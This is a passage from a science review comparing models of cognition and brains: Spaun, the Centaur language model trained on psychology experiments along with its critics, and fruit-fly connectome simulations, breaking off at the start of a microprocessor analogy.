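Spaun makes some of the same mistakes as people, recalling the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Eliasmith and colleagues ran 40 copies of the model at each list length, each copy with different randomly chosen neurons, and compared their recall with that of people who had seen digits flashed quickly. Of the 22 average human scores, one for each position in lists of four to seven digits, 17 fell within the model's 95 per cent confidence interval.

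On puzzles of the A7 type, Spaun scored 88 per cent, adjusted to make the scores comparable, against 89 per cent for people on similar items from a standard intelligence test. It recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits it had not trained on, compared with about 98 per cent for people. Like people, it took longer over larger counts. Its builders also deleted its neurons at the rate an ageing brain loses them, and SciTechDaily reports that they saw the same decline in ability.

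These matches are more impressive because the timing of Spaun's responses depends on only four adjustable numbers, the speeds at which its neurotransmitters act, and the modellers took those from measurements. But the modellers already knew how people forget lists when they chose the architecture. Predictions of results nobody has yet seen are stronger evidence, and the question-answering task produced one.

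Spaun cannot learn a new kind of task. A person who can repeat a list needs only a sentence of instruction to repeat it backwards, but Spaun's builders would have to add the steps. Eliasmith and colleagues think that adding some new tasks would be straightforward. The connections between Spaun's neurons change only in the three-choice task. In the pattern and reasoning tasks, it works out a relation, holds it in memory and uses it, without any lasting change to those connections. The model also cannot move its eye or its attention, has hardly any concepts beyond the ten digits, and lacks many brain areas. Spaun answers part of Newell's complaint, because one set of mechanisms performs eight different tasks, but its builders chose the tasks and decided how to coordinate them.

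### Centaur: a language model trained on experiments

Centaur has no such built-in account of how people think. Its makers took an existing language model, an artificial neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and adjusted it until it predicted what people did in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz, who led the work, was drawn to language models because, as he told The New York Times (2025), they had "a tiny bit of this humanlike generality".

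Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, first collected data from 160 experiments on memory, learning, gambling and other kinds of decision. The collection, called Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as plain text. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and the text describes each tree in turn. In one case, the participant saw a tree with a certain amount of leaves and branches in the north garden, pressed the key to reject it, got no points, and would have got 50 by accepting it.

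At every point where the participant made a choice, the language model assigned a probability to each possible response, and training raised the probability of the one the person had actually given. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 70 billion connection strengths, and Binz's team left all of them as they were. They added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the input to the layer, Y is its output and W is the original table of connection strengths. The tables L₁ and L₂ are new, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ only 8 rows, so together they hold 131,072. Across the whole model, the new tables add about 105 million numbers, or 0.15 per cent of the original total. Training these added numbers took five days on one graphics processor.

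### How well Centaur predicts

The team trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Zero is a perfect score. Guessing between two options scores 0.69, and guessing among three scores 1.10. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with established cognitive models, each designed for one kind of experiment.

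| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments those models covered. The average margin was 0.13, so Centaur gave people's actual choices about 14 per cent more probability than the cognitive models did.

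The task in the second row is the two-step task. In its usual form, the participant picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. There the participant picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure, and the chances of treasure drift over time. If a rocket makes one of its rare trips and the participant finds treasure, somebody who simply repeats whatever led to treasure will choose the same rocket again, while somebody who thinks about where the rockets usually go will choose the other one. Centaur was trained on the version with rockets, and its predictions were still accurate when the test used magic carpets instead.

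The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, but the team gave each model one set of settings for all participants. For the new experiments, they took these settings from the most similar experiment in the training data. A score of 0.98 on a choice among three options is hardly better than guessing, so the third row shows mainly that the older model's settings did not transfer.

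Binz's team also tested whether Centaur could reproduce behaviour as well as predict it. They let it play the two-step task by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text. Some runs repeated what had paid off, some planned, and some did a mixture, in much the same proportions as people. In a test with economic games, it predicted the moves of human players correctly 64 per cent of the time but those of an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time, as the human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the 64 per cent as a result for the experiments in general, but it comes from this test alone.)

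The evidence from brain recordings is weaker. In one study, 94 people had performed the two-step task in a scanner that measures blood flow. The team used Centaur's internal activity to predict the activity of each brain region, fitting a linear formula to part of each person's data and testing it on the rest. Centaur's activity predicted the recordings better than Llama's. In recordings of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was barely detectable when the team pooled all the network's layers and not significant in any single layer.

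Even a clear match would not show that Centaur and the brain work alike, because two systems that respond to the same events often have correlated activity. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show how easily such matches arise by asking ordinary language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. But they had given the models an example of a real pattern, so we can learn little about Centaur from the test.

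### What Centaur learned from the data

Several groups suspect that Centaur relies partly on a shortcut, predicting people's choices from their earlier ones. Many people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the text described no task, but in other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing. Binz's tests with a new story and a third option couldn't rule out this shortcut, because Centaur still saw each participant's previous choices.

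Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the string of keys the participant had pressed, it beat the models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

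The condition with only the keys is the strongest evidence, because it gave the model no information about what the task was. The condition with the order to answer J is less convincing. Centaur was supposed to predict what a particular person would do, and the rest of the text showed that person pressing other keys, so a good predictor should ignore the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was making some use of the task description.

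Patterns in people's choices are real facts about people, and a model that captures them is not cheating. The trouble is that a good score can hide the absence of everything else. Imagine somebody who chooses the left-hand machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right-hand one 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the last 99 trials. It would never discover the change for itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur make its own choices in a task of this kind, where the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. In some runs it never switched, and Llama, without the extra training, adapted more like the learner whose choices Centaur had just predicted better. (That learner was itself a simple simulation rather than a person.)

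They also used the horizon task, in which people try the less familiar option more often when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz's team had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task and explored to a similar degree. Both findings can be true because a player can earn a normal total without adjusting to the number of choices left, but the task's designers wanted to measure that adjustment. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, people have to work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using the old rule, or lost the right one, much more often than people do.

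Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model has none of the basic limits of the human mind. According to a report in the journal *Science*, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Spaun reproduces the human limit with far less data because its memory is limited by the way it works. Training on human choices gave Centaur no such limit, and its errors on short lists come from imitation.

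### Prediction without understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who wrote *The Brain Abstracted*, argues that brain science faces a trade-off between how accurately a model predicts and how much understanding it gives. In the motor cortex, for example, a simple formula that relates a cell's firing to the direction of an arm movement gives researchers an idea of what the cell contributes. An artificial neural network trained on the same recordings predicts the movement better but gives them no comparable idea. A model that people can grasp has to leave things out, as Rosenblueth and Wiener argued, and in a system as complicated as a brain, those omissions make it less accurate. Chirimuuta also thinks that a model can give understanding even though it is, strictly speaking, false.

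Spaun and Centaur are near the two ends of this trade-off. If Spaun confuses two digits, a researcher can trace the mistake to leftovers in its memory, because each part of the model has a stated job, but it can do very few tasks. Centaur predicts people's choices in more than a hundred experiments, but nobody can say how it arrives at a prediction. Its critics had to investigate it as psychologists investigate people, by changing its input and observing its output. Understanding Spaun doesn't guarantee understanding the brain, though, because its account of memory is a clear hypothesis about the prefrontal cortex that may be wrong.

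Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur's opacity disqualifies it as a step towards Newell's goal. A theory of the mind has to rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories that grow stronger the longer they go unused, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict a creature with such memories as readily as a person, given the data. Orr and colleagues also note that the model has 7,000 connection strengths for every choice in its training data. That comparison is a little unfair because the training adjusted only about ten for every choice, though that is still a lot compared with Spaun's four numbers in total. They add that Centaur stops learning once its training ends and does not specify how long any mental process takes, so it fails several of Newell's tests for a theory of the mind.

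They also object that Centaur performs only one task, predicting the next piece of text, and that its generality comes from the people who turned 160 experiments into text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) likewise denies that such models are general. This seems too quick, because a person who does 160 experiments at a keyboard also only presses keys. What matters is the processing that produces each response, and the better objection is that nobody knows what that processing is in Centaur.

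Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure the gap. In the two-step task, they gave Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human behaviour and 0.17 for having the mechanisms that theories of human learning describe, such as a small working memory and estimates that change after every reward. These scores depend on which mechanisms they counted. They also found that ordinary language models, given notes on the task's rewards, came close to Centaur on another measure, scoring 0.54 to 0.58 against its 0.51 (lower is better). But the notes included the reward on the current trial, which a participant could not have known when choosing. When they removed it, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of guessing.

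Binz's team proposes using Centaur to find explanations, not as an explanation in itself. In their example, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts, some more reliable than others. A separate AI model produced the hypothesis that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this hypothesis fitted people's choices better than the older theories did but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

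The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend of two scores, using a number σ between 0 and 1 to set the balance. One score counts every good rating as 1, and the other counts it as 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, from the most to the least reliable expert.

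Suppose that only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. Product A scores 1 under both rules, so its blended score is 1. Product B scores 2 by counting and 0.375 by reliability:

score of B = 2(1 − σ) + 0.375σ = 2 − 1.625σ

A person whose σ is above about 0.62 will tend to choose A, and one whose σ is lower will tend to choose B. The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, so in this small task a model that anyone can understand was no less accurate. The researchers learned from Centaur that there was still something to find, and where to look for it.

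Critics could reply that theories found this way might describe Centaur instead of people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering them. Three of Centaur's makers worked on the paper with one of the critics who had tested Centaur with Namazova. They set up a loop in which AI agents propose theories, design experiments to tell them apart, and rewrite whichever theory does worse. Centaur replaced the human participants in every experiment in the loop. The task was again a choice between two products, now with ratings on a finer scale. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people.

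The better theory holds that people consult the most reliable ratings first, stop if one difference is large enough, and otherwise weigh everything up. Its predictions of the share of people choosing each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, against 33 and 40 for the two textbook theories the loop started from. Theories that the same loop produced with human participants did slightly better, at about 13, but the loop had derived them from those same ten experiments. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a stand-in for people only has to get right the differences between the theories being compared, and need not behave like people in every respect.

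The argument is sound, though the task suited Centaur because it closely resembled one in the training data. Each choice was also independent of the last, so the model's reliance on sequences could do no harm. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves away from the training data or when the competing theories make similar predictions.

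## Fruit fly models built from a wiring diagram

Spaun and Centaur imitate some of what people do without copying anybody's brain cell by cell. The most successful attempt to copy a brain so far is a model of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Flies do much more than the worm, including walking, flying, grooming, courting and remembering smells, and neuroscientists now have their wiring as well. A model with that wiring, one simple rule for every neuron and one adjustable number has correctly predicted which neurons make a living fly feed or clean itself. This is the best evidence yet that a copied structure can reproduce function, though videos of simulated flies walking and playing games have made the evidence look stronger than it is.

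### The maps

In October 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain. According to FlyWire, the consortium's website, it contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. That is about 460 times as many neurons as the worm has, and about one for every 600,000 in a human brain. Software traced the cells through the electron micrographs, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) recounts in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

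The female map stops at the neck. The motor neurons that control a fly's legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, its counterpart of the spinal cord, and descending neurons carry signals there from the brain. A team from the Janelia Research Campus, Google and two institutions in Cambridge mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single male. Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), was followed by a paper in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. The male map has about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and anyone can download its connections as a 1.1-gigabyte file, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Another recent map, BANC, covers the brain and nerve cord of a female.

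### One rule for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female brain into a running model with as few additions as they could. They used 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of the map, and every one of them follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations:

τₘ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

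Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the push it is getting from other neurons. The voltage leaks back towards rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds, and the push dies away faster, with a τₛ of 5 milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 and ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches each target 1.8 milliseconds after that and changes the target's g:

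Δg = ± 0.275 mV × (number of synapses)

The number of synapses comes from the map. The sign comes from the sending neuron's transmitter, which software predicted from the microscope images. In the model, acetylcholine excites, while GABA and glutamate inhibit. Earlier studies of flies supplied all the other values except 0.275, which Shiu and colleagues chose so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a certain feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

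Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. One spike from A raises B's g by 27.5 millivolts. B's voltage rises much less than that, because g decays before the voltage can catch up. The voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at −47.7 millivolts, short of the threshold, then falls back toward rest. If A spikes again 10 milliseconds after the first spike, B's voltage has not yet returned to rest, and B fires about 3 milliseconds after the second spike. If the second spike comes 50 milliseconds after the first, B reaches only −47.2 millivolts and does not fire.

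If A again sends two spikes 10 milliseconds apart, but an inhibitory neuron with 30 synapses onto B fires at the same time as the second, the inhibition reduces the push on B by 8.25 millivolts. B peaks at −45.4 millivolts and does not spike. A would need 162 synapses onto B to make it fire from rest with a single spike.

Nothing in this model fires by itself. The experimenter switches on some sensory neurons and watches which of the others respond.

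### What living flies did

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a long folding mouthpart. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar neurons, up to 455 other neurons responded, including MN9. They then tested the 200 strongest responders one at a time, both by switching each one on alone and by silencing it while the sugar neurons were firing. Switched on alone, 47 of them made MN9 fire, and silencing any one of 14 of those 47 noticeably weakened MN9's response. The result depended on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, switching on the sugar neurons activated MN9 in 1 run out of 100, compared with every run on the real map.

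This partly answers Arbib's warning. The researchers copied nearly everything, then used the copy to find the few cells that matter for one behaviour, which would have been very slow in living animals.

Researchers checked many of the model's predictions in flies. In the largest test, they engineered flies so that red light would switch on a single type of neuron, and tested 106 types from the brain's feeding area this way. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted no response from switching on any of the other 95, but 4 of them produced one.

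Some of the model's predictions were surprising. It predicted that taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e suppress MN9 unless the sugar signal is strong, although researchers had thought these neurons helped attract flies to mild salt. In living flies, switching on the Ir94e neurons stopped many from reaching for weak sugar water but not for strong sugar water. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae have direct synapses onto the same cell, 103 from one group and 78 from the other. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would excite the cell, even though both connect to it directly. This is apparently because the other group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. Recordings from flies confirmed the difference, but nobody has yet tested the explanation.

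The model was right on 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could check. Of the 164, 106 came from the red-light screen, in which most cell types produced no response. Always predicting "no response" would have been right on 92 of the 106 (87 per cent), while the model was right on 101 (95 per cent). On the other 58 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and changing that number by 30 per cent in either direction lowered overall accuracy only to between 85 and 88 per cent.

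Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not the simulated one. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom, which is inhibitory, works by silencing another inhibitory cell that normally holds the response back. Every neuron in the model has a resting firing rate of zero, so Phantom has no activity to silence. The model also fails for another cell type, Usnea, which seems to depend on peptides that the model omits. The results also depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

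The fly model did much better than the worm model that Randi and colleagues built from wiring, but its test was easier. Randi's team compared how strongly each neuron affected every other, while Shiu's team mostly asked whether a particular neuron would respond, in circuits that run fairly directly from taste or touch to movement. They did not claim to predict firing rates, and cited the worm result as a warning about circuits in which signals travel outside synapses.

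### Training what the map leaves out

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring but used training to find the properties. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The eye consists of repeating columns, so they assumed that all cells of a type are alike. That left 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the wiring diagram, they would have needed to estimate more than a million.

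They trained the network on clips from an animated film to work out how each part of a scene is moving, as a fly's eye presumably does. A small second network estimated the motion from the cells' activity, but it received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated fly circuit had to compare earlier and later images. The team repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and used no recordings of neurons.

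The researchers then compared the ten models that did the task best with measurements from 26 published studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds to light getting brighter or darker, and the typical prediction across the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the two families of cells known to be the fly's motion detectors, respond to motion. T4 responded to bright moving edges and T5 to dark ones, as in living flies.

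The wiring and the task both mattered. Models with the real wiring but random settings correctly predicted the preference for bright or dark but got the direction of motion wrong. Models built only from which cell types connect to which, without the pattern of connections between single cells, did badly after the same training.

Even so, the wiring diagram and the task together did not fully determine the models' behaviour. In real flies, the T4c subtype responds most strongly to upward motion. Among the 50 trained models, T4c responded most strongly to upward motion in some, to downward motion in others, and to neither in the rest. These groups had average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so they are hard to tell apart by performance alone. A single recording from a T4c cell would be enough to identify the right group. The models in that group were also right about two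 of the cells that feed T4c.

The model also explains how T4 cells detect the direction of motion. Each T4 cell receives fast excitation from one part of its receptive field and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring part. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the excitatory side first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so the two signals arrive together and largely cancel. Wilfrid Rall's model cell also detected direction from the timing of its inputs, but it needed a long dendrite to delay them. In the fly model, other cells supply the delay, so a modeller can leave out the dendrites, at least for this computation.

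The models also predicted motion sensitivity in several cell types where nobody had found it. Jakob Macke, one of the project's leaders, told The Transmitter that whether real cells behave this way is "an empirical question".

### Walking

Both of those models cover only the head. To learn how the wiring produces walking, researchers have turned to maps of the nerve cord. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the cord and activated the descending neurons one type at a time. DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for walking, drove the legs most rhythmically. By pruning the network, they found that three neurons, one inhibitory and two excitatory, were enough to generate the rhythm in the simulation.

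However, a rhythm is weak evidence about the wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and compared each with 30 scrambled versions that kept progressively more of the real network's general statistics. Many of the scrambled networks oscillated more regularly than the real ones, but they were worse at coordinating muscles that pull a joint in opposite directions. On a scale where 1 means all such pairs alternate perfectly and a negative score means they pull together, the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and the best scrambled versions scored 0.14 and 0.08.

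Guan and colleagues traced the difference to a pattern that Sherrington described more than a century ago. In the real wiring, a neuron that excites one muscle's motor neurons usually inhibits those of the opposing muscle, through a cell in between. None of the scrambled networks had this pattern. When the team swapped some inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, the network lost its coordination but kept its rhythm. Their model has no body or sense of leg position, and like Shiu's, it depends on the assumption that glutamate inhibits.

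Janelia is working towards a virtual fly that moves its body using the wiring of a real fly. Its earlier virtual fly walked and flew under the control of an artificial network that had learned to imitate real flies from films. Roman Vaxenburg, who led the project, called the network "a little brain" in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*. At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, Mason McGill presented a successor that includes the map of the nerve cord. According to a Chinese news report on the meeting, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), the team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. They also connected thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons, and used machine learning for what the map leaves out.

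When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons showed activity similar to that in living flies making the same movement. Activating those neurons during forward walking made the simulated fly turn. Comparing neural activity is a better test than lifelike walking because it shows whether the model works like the animal internally. The team had not released the model at the time of the meeting, so other groups could not yet check how much of the result came from the training.

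### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video, a simulated fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. The program repeats four steps:

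1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates sugar neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads a handful of output neurons. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, another controls forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
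4. Separate controllers turn those signals into leg movements, the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and its new position changes what the senses pick up.

The loop is complete, but the brain contributes little to it. The controllers that move the legs had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body. The program uses only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly. The simulated fly's eyes run the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon calls their signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

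The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the model leaves out the part of the nervous system that coordinates the legs, so we can learn very little about the connectome from its walking. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, one of the leaders of the visual-system project, made this criticism in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The simulated fly that walks using a worm's wiring supports this point. Shiu partly agreed with the critics and said it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly". The feeding and grooming are better supported, because he and his colleagues had already tested those circuits in living flies.

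Some accounts, including Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), credit Eon's fly with 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". That number is the share of 164 laboratory predictions that held for the 2024 brain model, which had no body. It does not measure how closely the simulated fly's behaviour resembles a real fly's, and Eon's own explanation gives no such figure. The original announcement, which Human Progress reposted, mentions 95 per cent accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. That also refers to the model without a body and matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the screen with red light.

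### Flies that play games

When the male map came out in *Cell*, programmers downloaded it and within days were posting videos of fly brains playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Gizmodo (2026) describes two of these projects. In Alex Wormuth's version of Doom, each frame of the game stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, and the program translates neural activity into key presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a punishment signal. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

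Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it was barely using what it saw. Other programmers had put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or had trained the connectome's own connections. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point", because the training could have found a way to play with some other network. He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

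*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's rig that runs all 166,700 neurons of the male map with Shiu's settings. A webcam provides vision, and the leg motor neurons drive a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors feed back into the neurons for balance and leg position, whereas the only feedback in the Doom and Mario projects is the next picture on the screen.

Learning is also missing. In a real fly, dopamine drives learning by changing the strength of synapses. The fly's map, like the worm's, doesn't include the rule for these changes, so a dopamine signal in a simulated fly has no lasting effect unless the programmer adds a rule. Eon acknowledges that its fly largely lacks learning, hunger, hormones and other internal states.

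A more serious reason to train a network with a fly's wiring is to find out whether evolution's design is a good starting point for AI. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the female brain's wiring as the layout of a controller and trained it to move a simulated fly. This controller needed less training than the other networks they tried. Popular AI mentions two further results. A network with the male map's wiring did better than scrambled versions on two artificial cognitive tasks, but real wiring gave no consistent advantage on a hashing task, which involves turning data into short codes. So far, the fly's wiring has shown a modest advantage on small problems.

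### An untrained fly in a body

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used no training. They ran the 172,433 cells of the BANC map with Shiu's settings and connected them to a simulated body by two fixed, hand-written rules. In nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls, the simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. When they rewired the network, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections but changing its partners, the fly reached 18 per cent. A random walk at the fly's speed reached 7 per cent.

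This result doesn't prove that the wiring can navigate, because one of the hand-written rules handles much of the steering. The rule turns the body by the difference in smell between the fly's left and right, multiplied by a number from the network. That number comes from the output cells of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, and is positive when the cells that promote approach outweigh those that promote avoidance. When the team fixed the number by hand at about its usual value, even a simulated fly without a mushroom body found all the food in a smaller arena. The wiring therefore determined whether the smell was attractive, and the rule used that to set the direction of the turn. Minnick and colleagues say they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

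Their tests without the body are more informative. They drove 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and 7 behaved as they should and stopped working when the team scrambled the wiring. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input synapses. The failures again showed what the map lacks. When a fly sees something looming, a cell called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump, partly through gap junctions. The map includes only chemical synapses, so the signal stopped there until the researchers added the missing connection by hand. One steering neuron, DNa02, made the simulated fly turn the wrong way, because a real fly turns partly by weakening its strides on one side, and the simulated network was silent, with no ongoing walking activity to reduce.

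The team also gave the fly a way to learn by adding a rule that a punishment signal weakens the synapses from the mushroom body's memory cells to its output cells. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. But punishment without any odour had nearly the same effect, so the flies had not learned anything about the smell. In the model, 68 per cent of the memory cells fired for any odour, and they kept firing without one. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent respond. After the researchers reduced one class of synapses to 15 per cent of its mapped strength, the flies avoided the smell only if punishment had come with it. The wiring supported learning after this one correction, but the researchers supplied the learning rule and the punishment.

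The simulated flies get their behaviour from very different sources, so it helps to compare those sources and the effects of scrambling the wiring.

| Model | What the map supplied | What training or people supplied | Result with altered wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Connections, synapse counts and, with software, signs | One fitted number, one rule for all neurons | Sugar reached MN9 in 1 of 100 runs |
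| Lappalainen and colleagues | Connections and relative strengths | 734 trained numbers and a translating network | Poor predictions from wiring by cell type alone |
| Guan and colleagues | Connections of the leg circuits | Three global settings, chosen by search | Rhythm survived, coordination did not |
| Eon Systems | The brain's response to taste and touch | Trained walking, hand-set links to the body | None in the company's account |
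| Minnick and colleagues | Attraction to the odour | The turning rule, the gait and the learning rule | 18 per cent of odour sources, against 95 |

Nobody yet knows how closely activity in any of the whole-brain models matches activity across a whole living brain. The tests so far cover selected circuits, and most measure only whether a neuron responds, not how much or when. A stricter test would need wiring and activity data from the same animal, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as exceptionally rare. It is also unclear how well the 2 per cent rule and the simple neurons would work for animals in which learning shapes more of the wiring, as in the mammalian cortex. No team has yet tried the roadmap's memory test on a fly, for example with a smell that the animal had learned to avoid.

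## Two tests of understanding: a microprocessor and a worm-fly hybrid

The fly models are hard to judge because nobody knows what a complete explanation of a fly's brain would look like. Two groups avoided this problem by testing cases where they already knew the answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers fully understand. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, gave a simulated fly a worm's brain and trained it to walk. The chip experiment tests Arbib's warning in practice, because its subject was an exact copy. The sphinx experiment tests how much can be inferred about a model's inner workings from its lifelike behaviour.

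### A chip in place of a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed its casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and mapped 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. Software built from this map, the chip's connectome, computes the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

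By the roadmap's definition, the simulated microprocessor is an emulation, and a far better one than any made of an animal. The wiring was enough to build it because the transistors are all of the same kind and always respond to the same input in the same way. The worm's wiring map does not specify how its neurons respond to input.

Engineers can describe the chip at every level. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which each hold a number, and the arithmetic unit, which adds. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would lead to this description. They treated the three games as the chip's behaviour, and counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. The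 simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so the data cover only their opening seconds.

### What the methods found

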